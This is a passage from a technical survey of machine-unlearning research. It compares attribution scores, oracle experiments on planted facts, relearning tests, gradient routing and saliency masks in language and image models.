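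Another cause is that some later neurons normally oppose what an earlier part adds. If a head adds x and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the response, and the score falls by only 0.3x. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this accounts for self-repair in general. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, and gradually changed the signal in one or two neurons that carry more than half of the judgement. Of the 81 later components they examined, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those opposed the original signal. On this account, the components opposed the signal all along rather than switching on as a backup. But they chose components linked to words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

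The same occlusion score can result from two kinds of repair, which have different consequences for unlearning. If a later neuron only stops opposing the deleted one, there is no second copy to find, and occlusion has correctly measured the deleted neuron's net effect. If a later layer supplies the answer from another source, the low score may lead a developer to overlook a neuron that holds the fact, and deleting that neuron alone would not be enough.

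None of these studies measured self-repair for memorised text, so they don't show how far it explains occlusion's results in Chang and colleagues' tests. Self-repair could also affect their deletion test for every score, because that test zeroes neurons. Grading in the planted test avoids this problem because it only compares the selected neurons with a known list.

### Neurons shared by related texts

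Deleting the neurons for one memorised sequence often damaged the model's memory of related sequences. When Chang and colleagues removed the neurons for one mailing address, GPT2-XL also lost parts of other addresses. Quotations from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible affected one another, as did the orders of the zodiac signs and the planets.

Chang and colleagues leave open whether the scores are too imprecise to separate these sequences or the model really uses the same neurons for them. If the model does share neurons, zeroing whole neurons to delete one address would harm others, even if the scores were perfect. *Reason to Rote* (2025) offers some support for sharing. In its experiments, the parts of a model that produced memorised wrong answers included the parts it used to reason correctly. However, it found those parts with a version of attribution patching, so this evidence also depends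 on an attribution score being right.

### Is planted text easier to find?

Planted text may be unusually easy to find, because Chang and colleagues forced 1% or less of a model's value vectors to hold a whole sentence, while ordinary training can spread a sentence over any of the model's weights. The training may also have made those vectors longer, which would raise their activation scores directly and could explain why such a simple score did well on Pythia. But some of the trained vectors may contribute nothing to the sentence, in which case the test would penalise a method for correctly leaving them out, a problem Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Boglioni and colleagues, who later used planted facts to test unlearning, add that the earlier planting did not mix in general language training.

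Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested how much the kind of text matters when a model is free to store it anywhere. They trained small models on 20,000 short children's stories plus 100 stories repeated 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. Removing the neurons picked by integrated gradients worked very well on the random strings but much less well on the natural stories, where it also did more damage to the model's general ability. They also prove, for a simplified network, that ordinary training favours storing natural text in features the model already uses for language. A method's success at finding where a model stores unusual text may therefore not predict whether it can find where the model stores a copyrighted novel.

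Forcing the text into known neurons from the start didn't allow clean removal either. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model so that repeated stories changed only one group of MLP neurons and all other stories changed only the rest. The model learned general language more slowly, and removing the first group still made it worse at stories it had never seen. The two groups had come to depend on each other while training together.

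## Unlearning when the true location is known

Chang and colleagues planted text in known neurons to check whether attribution scores could find it. Planting also allows a more direct test, in which an experimenter skips the score, gives an unlearning method the exact weights that hold the facts, and checks whether unlearning improves. If it doesn't, a more accurate score is unlikely to help.

Two groups have run this oracle test and drawn opposite conclusions. Lee and colleagues found that unlearning worked no better in the weights that held the facts than in other weights picked at random. Boglioni and colleagues, who built the LACUNA benchmark, found that unlearning confined to the right weights worked better overall and was often harder to undo. Their results conflict less than their conclusions, because the groups compared the oracle with different baselines and only one tried to recover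 the facts after unlearning.

### Three scores against random vectors

Before their oracle test, Lee and colleagues tried three existing scores on TOFU, where the model had to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. They used each score to select about 10% of the model's value vectors, then trained only those vectors with negative preference optimisation.

The activation score is the one Chang and colleagues used, here rescaled within each layer.

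MemFlex compares two gradients for each value vector. It replaces the answers in the forget set with random ones, computes the gradient of the loss, and averages over several replacements. It then does the same for the retain set. A vector qualifies if

cos(g_forget, g_retain) < 0.95 and |g_forget| > σ

where σ is a threshold that lets through about a tenth of the vectors. The aim is to find vectors that matter for the forget set but that unlearning can change without disturbing the rest. A cosine of 0.95 is an angle of about 18 degrees, so the rule excludes only vectors whose two gradients are nearly parallel.

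WAGLE scores each weight θ separately:

score = θ · g_f − (1/γ) · g_r · g_f

Here g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses for that weight. The first term estimates how setting the weight to zero would change the forget loss, so it is a fast substitute for ablation. The second term penalizes interference with the retain set, and γ measures how sharply the retain loss curves. Lee and colleagues averaged the scores of all the weights in a value vector.

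To compare the methods at similar levels of damage, they blended each unlearned model with the original in 21 proportions and measured each blend's extraction strength on the forgotten and retained authors. The area under the resulting curve is larger when a model can forget a lot while retaining a lot. They also report forget quality at the point where model utility has dropped to 95% of its starting value, using a logarithmic scale where values closer to zero are better.

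| Vectors trained | Area, Llama-3.1-8B | Forget quality (log), Llama-3.1-8B | Area, OLMo2-7B | Forget quality (log), OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Random vectors ranked first in every column. On Llama, their lead over WAGLE in area is smaller than the variation between random draws, but on OLMo2 the gaps are clear.

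The vectors chosen by attribution scores still seem to have had more influence on the model's answers than random ones. Lee and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until each run had forgotten nearly everything, and random vectors needed a rate six times as high as those chosen by activation or WAGLE. In TOFU, the forgotten and retained answers have the same form, so vectors that strongly influence one set probably also strongly influence the other.

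WAGLE's developers meant it for individual weights. Lee and colleagues repeated the test that way, training the top 80% of weights as the original method does. Random weights again did slightly better, with an area of 0.536 against 0.532 for WAGLE. This version of the test can't show much about location, though, because a random 80% of the weights includes on average 80% of WAGLE's picks.

### Unlearning in the right tenth and in the wrong tenth

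The scores might have lost simply because they picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues put the facts in a place they chose themselves:

1. They fine-tuned the whole model on the retained authors only. The result is the ideal that unlearning should reach.
2. They picked a random 10% of the value vectors and taught the model the forget set by changing only those.
3. They picked another random 10% that did not overlap with the first.
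4. They ran the same unlearning method twice from the same model, once on the vectors that held the facts (the oracle) and once on the others.

They did this with four unlearning objectives and five random seeds. The objectives were weighted gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). DPO trains the model to prefer a reply like "I don't know" to the old answer, and RMU pushes the model's internal state on forget-set text towards a fixed random direction.

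| Objective | Llama-3.1-8B, random | Llama-3.1-8B, oracle | OLMo2-7B, random | OLMo2-7B, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The table gives the areas; with the eight comparisons of forget quality included, the oracle won nine of 16. No p-value was below 0.3. With five seeds, a small advantage could go undetected, but the average areas never differed by more than 0.007, while switching objectives changed the area by up to 0.2. In a smaller check on invented phone numbers, email addresses and similar records, the oracle scored 0.482 and the random vectors 0.473, and this difference was also not significant.

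One weakness is that none of these runs came close to real forgetting. The best average forget quality in the oracle test was −8.56, whereas a p-value of 0.05 would be −1.3 in base-10 logarithms or −3.0 in natural ones. When the models retained 95% of their utility, all of them were still easy to tell apart from one that had never seen the authors. The right location might matter more for a method that comes closer to real forgetting.

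Lee and colleagues themselves raised a related objection, that none of the four objectives specifies what the value vectors should return to. Each objective depends only on the model's answers or its state at one layer, so an optimiser may find some other way to satisfy it even when updating the right vectors. They therefore ran a follow-up on Llama that directly trained each MLP's output to match that of the same MLP in the ideal model. Training the wrong tenth of the vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as training the right tenth.

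A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that learning a fact changed one value vector by +3 in the direction of the answer. On the question about that fact, its neuron has an activation of 2, so this change adds 6 to the layer's output in that direction. A neuron outside the planted region has an activation of 1 on the same question. If unlearning changes that neuron's vector by −6, the two changes cancel and the layer's output is the same as before the model learned the fact. On an unrelated question, the activations might be 1 and 3, so the changes would add up to 3 − 18 = −15, which could make the answer wrong. But a tenth of the value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B is about 1,400 per layer, so many combinations of changes are possible, including some that do little harm on other questions.

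After such an edit, the +3 is still in the model. None of the measurements above would detect it, and Lee and colleagues did not run a relearning test.

### Personal data planted in scattered weights

In July 2026, Boglioni and colleagues released a benchmark consisting of two open models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, that they had trained further on records of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a mask covering 5% of the model's weights, with no overlap between masks. They picked individual weights at random, so each mask is scattered through the whole model instead of covering complete neurons or layers. When the model trained on a person's record, only the weights in the mask for that person's group changed.

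With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorised the records well enough to be usable. Chang and colleagues had fitted a single sentence into 0.1% of a model's value vectors, but these models had to learn many people's details alongside ordinary text.

Three groups supply the facts to forget, and three supply the facts to keep. Each of the four kinds of data (email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers) has 100 records to forget and 100 to keep, and the model could recite all of them before unlearning. The kept records always differ in kind from the forgotten ones, because some unlearning methods did badly when both were the same kind. This makes the task easier than TOFU, where a model must forget one author's birthplace and remember another's.

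Boglioni and colleagues tested three existing methods and an oracle:

- AlphaEdit is an editing method built on ROME and MEMIT. It multiplies its change to an MLP's output matrix by a projection P, chosen so that P times the key of any protected fact is zero. The edited matrix then gives the same output as before for protected facts. If a forgotten fact has a key much like the protected ones, though, the projection also removes most of the edit.
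- MemFlex, in this test, selects whole components of the model by their gradients and trains only those.
- SimNPO is a simpler form of negative preference optimisation. Where the original scales its updates by the answer's probability relative to the starting model, SimNPO uses the current probability alone, adjusted for the length of the answer. It can change any weight.
- The oracle runs gradient difference, which is gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and changes only the weights in the forget groups' masks.

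### Measuring where an update went

To see whether a method changed the right weights, Boglioni and colleagues gave every weight a score, such as how far it moved during unlearning or how far it returned towards its value before planting. They computed the AUC, the probability that a random weight inside the mask scores higher than a random weight outside it. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They tried several kinds of score and kept the highest AUC for each method, so each was judged on its most favorable score.

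The results for email addresses are below. The third and fourth columns give the share of answer tokens where the model's top choice was correct, and the last gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The first number in each cell is for the 1B model and the second is for the 7B model.

| Method | AUC | Forgotten answers | Retained answers | Change in general knowledge (points) |
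|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 / 0.500 | 63.2% / 37.1% | 58.8% / 69.2% | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 / 0.500 | 36.8% / 1.6% | 98.0% / 100% | −1.5 / −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 / 0.512 | 17.7% / 9.8% | 100% / 100% | −1.8 / −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 / 0.911 | 1.6% / 1.6% | 100% / 100% | −1.2 / −1.5 |

The oracle's high AUC follows from its design, because the oracle can only change weights inside the mask. If each weight is scored by how far it moved, every weight outside the mask scores zero. An AUC of 0.915 would result if 83% of the masked weights moved and the other 17% tied with the frozen ones (0.83 + 0.17 × 0.5).

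The chance-level results for AlphaEdit and MemFlex are also less informative than they look, because a random scatter puts nearly the same share of masked weights in every layer, neuron and attention head. A method that chooses whole layers or components therefore can't target the masked weights through that choice, however good its score is. It could target them only by changing them more than their neighbours inside the components it edits. Boglioni and colleagues looked for this and did not find it. MemFlex might therefore still locate facts that ordinary training had concentrated in particular components. The benchmark also doesn't test causal tracing, because they did not run it. They edited layers 4 to 8, following earlier advice to edit early-to-middle layers.

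### Forgetting, damage and relearning

For email addresses, the oracle forgot at least as much as any other method and kept every retained answer. AlphaEdit damaged both sets of records, and stronger settings harmed them almost equally. Boglioni and colleagues trace this to the shared question-and-answer format, which makes the keys overlap. On the 7B model, MemFlex's top choices for the retained records were still right, so it seems to match the oracle, but its probability for those answers fell to almost zero, while the oracle's stayed at 99.9%.

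The oracle did not have the best result in every case. For phone numbers, MemFlex and SimNPO both left fewer tokens correct than the oracle on both models. On the 7B model, SimNPO left 1.1% correct and the oracle left 11.0%. But SimNPO lowered that model's general knowledge score by 25 to 31 points, depending on the kind of data, while the oracle never lowered it by more than 1.5.

For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about a separate set of people, then counted how many of the 100 forgotten records appeared at least once in 200 attempts. A large share of email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, a smaller share after SimNPO, and the smallest after the oracle. For the numerical data (phone numbers and driver's licences), SimNPO resisted relearning as well as the oracle did, although its updates were nearly indiscriminate.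 No phone numbers came back after MemFlex on the 7B model. Largely the same records came back after SimNPO and after the oracle, so some records may be harder to remove whichever weights a method changes.

Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The results for email addresses fit that conclusion, but the comparison can't establish it.

### Why the conclusions differ

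| | Lee and colleagues | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| Where the facts are | A random 10% of value vectors | A scattered 5% of all weights for each group |
| What the oracle is compared with | The same objective on a different 10% | Other methods with other objectives |
| Facts to keep | The same kind as the facts to forget | A different kind |
| Relearning test | No | Yes |

The oracle in LACUNA differs from SimNPO in at least three ways. It is given the right location, it uses another objective, and it freezes most of the model. Freezing alone could explain much of the difference in general knowledge, because it protects most of the weights from damage. Tuning could explain some of it too. SimNPO ran at twice the oracle's learning rate on the 7B model, where it did such harm. On the 1B model the rates were equal, and the losses in general knowledge were 1.8 and 1.2 points.

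Running gradient difference on an equally large random set of weights outside the mask would distinguish between these explanations, but Boglioni and colleagues include no such control in their comparison, even in the appendix. The appendix uses "random" to describe how they drew the masks for planting.

Lee and colleagues included the control, and their result suggests that forgetting and retention would have been about the same with the wrong mask. Their experiment does not show whether the facts would have come back more easily with that mask. Both groups may be right, and location may matter little for how well a model appears to forget but a good deal for how long the forgetting lasts.

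### Random controls on both benchmarks

In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) later ran the missing control for attribution scores, though not for the oracle. They used ten methods, one of them random, to select equal numbers of value vectors, and trained each selection with the same objective. They tested on a version of TOFU and on LACUNA's 7B model, measuring the gain in forgetting minus the damage to other behaviour. The table gives each score's result minus the result for random vectors, so a negative number means that random vectors did better. "Storage" is their own score for where a fact is stored, and NPO is negative preference optimisation. The two benchmarks use different scales.

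| Score | TOFU, NPO | TOFU, SimNPO | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | −0.04 | −0.15 | +1.07 | +0.55 |
| MemFlex | −0.09 | −0.20 | +1.27 | +0.71 |
| WAGLE | −0.13 | −0.29 | +1.15 | +0.44 |
| Storage | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.73 | +0.45 |

The TOFU results repeat the finding of Lee and colleagues with other models, while the LACUNA results reverse it. One possible explanation for the reversal is that the scores find the planted data. Every value vector in LACUNA holds about the same share of masked weights, but planting may have changed those weights more in some vectors than in others, which a score could detect. A simpler explanation is that high scores go to influential vectors. Changing these vectors does less harm on LACUNA, where the kept records are of a different kind from the forgotten ones, than on TOFU, where it damages similar facts that the model should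 keep.

The ranking also depended on the unlearning objective. A causal score called Projected Causal ranked first of ten on LACUNA with negative preference optimisation but eighth with SimNPO. If an attribution score only had to locate the facts, the best score shouldn't change with the method used to remove them.

Qian and colleagues also planted facts in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, either through the model's own weights or through LoRA, a set of small matrices added alongside them. Their storage score distinguished the two locations almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981. Yet unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, and the better place to unlearn a fact was where it was stored in only 17 cases. If about half the facts were in each part, this result would be expected whenever one part is easier to train, regardless of where the fact is stored. The experiment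 shows that an accurate location can be a poor guide to where to intervene. Like the study by Lee and colleagues, it has no relearning test.

### What relearning can reach

The way gradients work gives a reason to expect location to matter more once someone retrains the model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, point out that in a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the input it acts on. If that input is zero on the text used for retraining, the weight doesn't change. An edit to weights that are active on the forgotten facts but not on other text will therefore survive retraining on other text, while any further training can change weights that all text uses.

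They turned this into a score for an unlearning update. For each weight they compute how important it is on the forget set relative to the retain set, and the reverse, and then measure how well the pattern of squared changes matches each:

alignment gap = cos(forget importance, squared change) − cos(retain importance, squared change)

Across 30 unlearned models on TOFU, a larger gap was associated with less recovery after relearning (rank correlation −0.78). The total distance the weights had moved had a correlation of only −0.36 with recovery. The gap mostly separates methods that prune selected weights from methods that fine-tune all of them, and it is much less useful for ranking the fine-tuning methods among themselves.

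The same experiments show that we can learn little from a model's behaviour before relearning. The table gives extraction strength on forgotten TOFU authors for Llama-3.2-3B, before and after further training on a mixture of forgotten and retained data. Chen and colleagues designed forget-retain pruning to remove weights important for the forget set and spare those important for the retain set.

| Model | Before relearning | After relearning | Utility before relearning |
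|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the authors | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.658 |
| RMU | 0.054 | 0.755 | 0.664 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.082 | 0.281 | 0.663 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 0.093 | 0.195 | 0.555 |

RMU looked best at first but ended up worst by far. Forget-retain pruning held up better but lost a good deal of utility. It also differs from the other methods in more than the choice of weights, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of location either. Still, the results mean that two models with equal areas on the measure used by Lee and colleagues could behave very differently after a little retraining.

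The relearning test by Guo and colleagues suggests the opposite, since editing random parts of the model worked about as well as editing the lookup layers. But they did not know where the facts were stored, so their lookup edit did not test unlearning at a known true location.

### An experiment that would decide

The easiest way to settle the question is to add a relearning test to the design of Lee and colleagues, which already has an oracle, a matched random control and an ideal model for reference. On LACUNA, this would require one more kind of run. The experimenter would apply gradient difference to the weights in the true mask, to those in several random masks of the same size outside it, and to all the weights, tuning each with equal care. The experimenter would then blend each resulting model with the original to bring them all to the same level of forgetting and utility. Finally,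 the experimenter would retrain each model, along with one that had never seen the records, in the same way, once on other people's data and once on a few of the forgotten records.

If equally many records came back after unlearning in the true mask and in the random masks, the oracle's advantage in LACUNA came from its objective or from freezing most of the model, and better attribution scores would help little. If far more records came back with the random masks, the location matters for permanence, and the cancelling edits in the earlier example are a real danger. Weights chosen by an attribution score should be tested the same way, since a selection that only partly matches the true mask may bring none of the benefit.

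It would also help to plant the facts in whole neurons, not only in scattered weights, because methods like MemFlex would then have a chance of locating them correctly. Boglioni and colleagues tried both and found that the models memorised the facts about equally well.

Even a clear result would only show what happens with planted facts. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained in the ordinary way, with every weight free to change, may behave differently. Such a model may not store a fact in a small set of weights that an oracle could identify.

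### Choosing the location before training

Developers who control training can decide in advance where a model will store knowledge they may want to remove, so they don't have to search for it later. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by masking gradients. The model processes all text normally, but when it learns from text marked for later removal, the masks block or weaken updates outside a chosen region. Deleting that region afterwards should remove the knowledge.

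In their main test, they trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories that mention forests or trees. They added extra neurons, routed what the model learned from key words in those stories to them, deleted these neurons after training, and briefly trained the rest of the model to repair the damage. When they had marked only some of the forest stories, this method removed more of the ability than leaving the marked stories out of training, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. When they had marked every forest story, leaving them out was the most robust option. Routing also made the model perform worse on other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of text routed.

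Cloud and colleagues explain the result for partly marked data with an effect they call absorption. Once a region holds features for forests, the model also uses them on unmarked forest stories, so training is less likely to produce the same features elsewhere. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to a single number in the running state. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

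They then tried a 700-million-parameter model, routing 20 words about virology to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on text about hazardous biology (by 1.69). After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on web text, which corresponds to increases in perplexity of about 20% and 3%. The effect is selective, but a model with 20% higher perplexity has not lost its knowledge of virology.

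In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method. The original version blocks gradients at a layer's activations, which also disturbs what earlier layers learn and still lets some updates through to the layer's output weights. The newer version computes all gradients normally, then discards those for weights outside the region. On some of the text to be kept, it switches the region off so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. This addresses the problem Ghosal and colleagues ran into, where two groups of neurons trained together came to depend on each other.

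They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. After deleting these, they retrained the model on a mixture of biology and other articles and counted the steps until it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything.

| How biology was removed | Steps to recover it |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 |
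| Leaving out biology articles | 325 |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 350 |

After the reserved weights were deleted, the model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never trained on the articles, which is the right standard for a relearning test. It was slow partly because it was slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with equally weak models trained without biology articles, it matched them in the later stages of retraining. Training with reserved weights took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general ability.

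Little knowledge leaked out of the reserved region. A smaller model was trained on English and Spanish stories so that its Spanish could be removed, and 20% of the Spanish text was deliberately left unmarked. The rest of the model learned about as much Spanish from the 144 million unmarked tokens as it would have from 965,000 ordinary ones, less than 1% as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. All these models are tiny by current standards. Shilov and colleagues measured loss on biology articles, but did not test whether anyone could still use the model to do something dangerous.

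This approach is a promising way to avoid the attribution problem for hazardous subjects, which a developer can list before training begins. It doesn't help with models that have already been trained, or when someone asks a company to delete their address after a model has learned it. Unlearning in those cases still depends on finding the right weights after training, or on showing that finding them is unnecessary.

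## Gradient masks against random masks in image classifiers

Researchers can more easily test whether unlearning depends on changing the right weights in small image classifiers, because these are small enough to retrain without the forgotten images and use as a reference. *SalUn* (saliency unlearning; Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a widely used localised method for these models, uses gradients to select about half of a network's weights and changes only those. In a controlled comparison in 2026, changing a random half left just as much of a forgotten class in the network.

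### How SalUn works

SalUn computes the gradient of the ordinary classification loss on the forget set, L, for every weight θᵢ. It then builds a mask:

mᵢ = 1 if |∂L/∂θᵢ| ≥ γ, otherwise 0

The threshold γ is usually the median, so half the weights get a 1. SalUn then gives each image to be forgotten a random wrong label and trains the model on these labels for about ten passes through the data, changing only the weights with a 1.

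Fan and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They removed a random 10% of the training images and compared the result with a retrained network on four measures. Random labelling differed from the retrained network by an average of 7.15 percentage points without the mask and 1.13 points with it. All of the net improvement came from a privacy measure based on guessing whether the model trained on an image. The gap in accuracy on the forgotten images grew from 2.4 points to 3.7 with the mask.

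Fan and colleagues also changed the learning rate when they added the mask. They fixed it at 0.1 without the mask, but searched for the best value between 0.0001 and 0.01 with it. The improvement could therefore come from smaller, better-tuned updates. They did compare SalUn with a random mask for an image generator that had to forget airplanes. Their sample pictures show that the random mask produced noise for airplanes and worse images of some other classes.

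### Changing only the mask

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, kept everything fixed except the mask. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes. In each dataset they removed ten different classes, one at a time, with three random seeds for each. Every run combined wrong labels for the forgotten class with ordinary training on the rest. They compared five conditions:

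- Saliency trains the half of the weights with the largest absolute gradients, as in SalUn.
- Random trains a random half.
- No mask trains every weight.
- Fisher trains the half with the largest average squared gradients. If two batches of images give a weight gradients of +3 and −3, the plain average is 0 but the average square is 9.
- Early trains only the layers before the last of the network's four blocks, about a quarter of the weights.

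Accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 0% with the saliency mask, the random mask and no mask. Habbati and colleagues then examined the 512 numbers the network computes just before choosing a label, to see whether it still represented the class internally. In a test called prototype recovery, they averaged these numbers over five images of the forgotten class and checked whether other images of that class were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. They also trained a linear probe to recognise every class from the same numbers.

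Habbati and colleagues used equivalence tests to check whether two masks work equally well, counting them as equivalent if the data ruled out a difference of 5 points or more in either direction. They chose 5 points because recovery on CIFAR-10 varied by about 3 to 4 points between seeds.

| Prototype recovery of the forgotten class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 94.3% | 67.9% |
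| Saliency | 93.2% | 25.5% |
| Random | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Fisher | 93.4% | 25.6% |
| Early | 92.1% | 59.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5% | 25.5% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the saliency, random, Fisher and unmasked updates were equivalent. The class was about 52 points easier to recover after the saliency-masked update than after retraining. Neither mask had a consistent advantage when its size varied from 10% to 70% of the weights for three of the classes. The probe results for the saliency, random and unmasked updates were also equivalent, differing by at most 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100.

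This is good evidence that the saliency mask doesn't help this kind of update remove a class from the network's internal states, but weaker evidence about location in general. On CIFAR-10, recovery fell only from 94.3% before unlearning to about 93% afterwards, so no mask removed much, and a better objective might benefit more from updating the right weights. On CIFAR-100, the updates changed recovery a lot, but results for the same class could differ by more than 20 points between seeds. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes to settle that comparison.

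The probe also has a narrow range for showing differences between masks. On CIFAR-10, it recognised 98.0% of images from the forgotten class after SalUn, compared with 91.8% in a network never trained on that class. The 5-point margin covers most of this 6.2-point gap, although the actual differences between masks were far smaller.

### What a large gradient measures

The weights with the largest gradients are those where a small change would affect the loss most, but they need not be where the network stores the class. Suppose a network's output is w₁ × w₂, with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.5. The gradient is 0.5 for w₁ and 4 for w₂, so a gradient mask that selects one weight selects w₂. But setting either weight to zero makes the output zero. Training only w₁ would also remove the output, though w₁ would have to change more.

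The gradient can also be small for the images the network has learned best. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the correct class's output score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. An image with p = 0.6 gives a gradient of 0.4, while one with p = 0.999 gives 0.001. A few images classified with low confidence can therefore influence the mask more than many the network has learned thoroughly.

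Habbati and colleagues attribute the equal results to what they call gradient concentration. Before they applied any mask, the last two blocks and the final classifier held about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. They argue that every mask therefore acts on an update already concentrated in the same layers. The gradient for the retained images had a similar distribution, so the pattern isn't specific to the forgotten class.

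However, the mask sizes that Habbati and colleagues report imply that those layers (the last two blocks and the classifier) also hold about 94% of the network's weights, so a gradient spread evenly over the network would give almost the same figure. The saliency mask included a larger share of the first block's weights (67%) than of the last block's (48%). A simpler explanation is that a random half of the network includes about half of the last block, which is enough to make the same change there. The last block's internal states changed substantially with saliency, random and unmasked updates, while in all three cases those in earlier layers stayed close to the original.

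Habbati and colleagues also argue that SalUn selects much the same weights whichever class it has to forget. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. Masks for two CIFAR-10 classes had an average index of 0.397, compared with 0.333 for two random halves. From this they calculate what they call a specificity index:

(0.397 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.096

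The index of overlap between different classes' masks ranged from 0.09 to 0.11 across seeds and datasets, which the paper interprets as weak class specificity. But the index would be 1 if every class produced the same mask, so a low value means that the masks differ a good deal. A Jaccard index of 0.397 means that two classes' masks share about 57% of their weights, compared with 50% by chance. The differences aren't just scoring noise, because the Fisher and saliency masks for the same class shared about 91% of their weights on CIFAR-10 and 97% on CIFAR-100. SalUn's choice of weights therefore depends on the class, yet on CIFAR-10 it removed no more of the class than a random choice did.

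### Forcing the update into earlier layers

The early mask freezes the last block and the classifier, so it tests the concentration account directly. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, although on CIFAR-100 this typically took two or three passes through the data instead of one. Changing early weights changes the input to later layers, so the network can stop giving an answer without changes to its last block. Habbati and colleagues accept that this result refutes part of their account.

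The choice of layers did affect the internal states. On CIFAR-100, prototype recovery was 59.0% with the early mask and 25.5% with SalUn's late mask, which matched the retrained network. But the probe recognised 92.5% of the class after SalUn and 92.2% after the early update, compared with 87.4% after retraining. SalUn had changed the internal states for the class's images without making the images harder to identify, so prototype recovery alone would wrongly suggest that it had erased the class.

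All these results come from forgetting whole classes of low-resolution images, using one small architecture and a single type of objective. Habbati and colleagues say that masks may still save computation or make training easier, and that they don't dispute SalUn's reported results for model outputs or image generation.

The objective may also have been less random than Habbati and colleagues intended. With the saliency mask, the random mask or no mask, the network labelled most forgotten airplanes as automobiles, most automobiles as birds and most birds as cats. Each wrong label is the next class in CIFAR-10's alphabetical list. Habbati and colleagues attribute the errors to similarities in the network's internal states, but automobiles look more like trucks than like birds. The code may instead have given every image of a class the same wrong label. A network can learn that by renaming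 the class, which would leave the class's images grouped together and easy to recover.

### Single images that depend on a few neurons

Gradients may be a better guide when the target is one memorised image. Before working on TOFU, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, gave 10% of CIFAR-10's training images wrong labels and trained a nine-layer network until it reproduced almost all of them. They then took 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images. For each one, they zeroed the most important channel (a convolutional layer's equivalent of a neuron), recomputed the scores, and repeated this until the network's answer changed. The score was the gradient of

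loss on the chosen image − average loss on a batch of training images

The second term steers the search away from channels that are important for other images. Changing the answer took an average of 5.1 channels for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing the channels for a mislabelled image also did less damage to accuracy on the other training images.

This doesn't prove that five channels held the memory. A mislabelled cat still looks like a cat, so much of the network probably pushes the output towards the true label. The memorised label may then have only a narrow lead, and removing a few channels can reverse it even if many others also contribute to the memorised label.

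The channels were spread over several layers. Maini and colleagues compared gradients layer by layer, correcting for the number of weights in each, and no layer stood out for the mislabelled images. They also reset one layer at a time and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the memorised wrong labels, even though the retraining had left those images out. The other layers had kept enough information to reproduce those labels, so unlearning confined to one layer could easily fail.

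They also tried choosing the location in advance by reserving some neurons that were active only for particular training images. Deleting these neurons cut accuracy on mislabelled training images, measured against their wrong labels, from 99.3% to 3.1%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because the model misclassified unusual or ambiguous ones. Accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

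### Why a class may differ from an example

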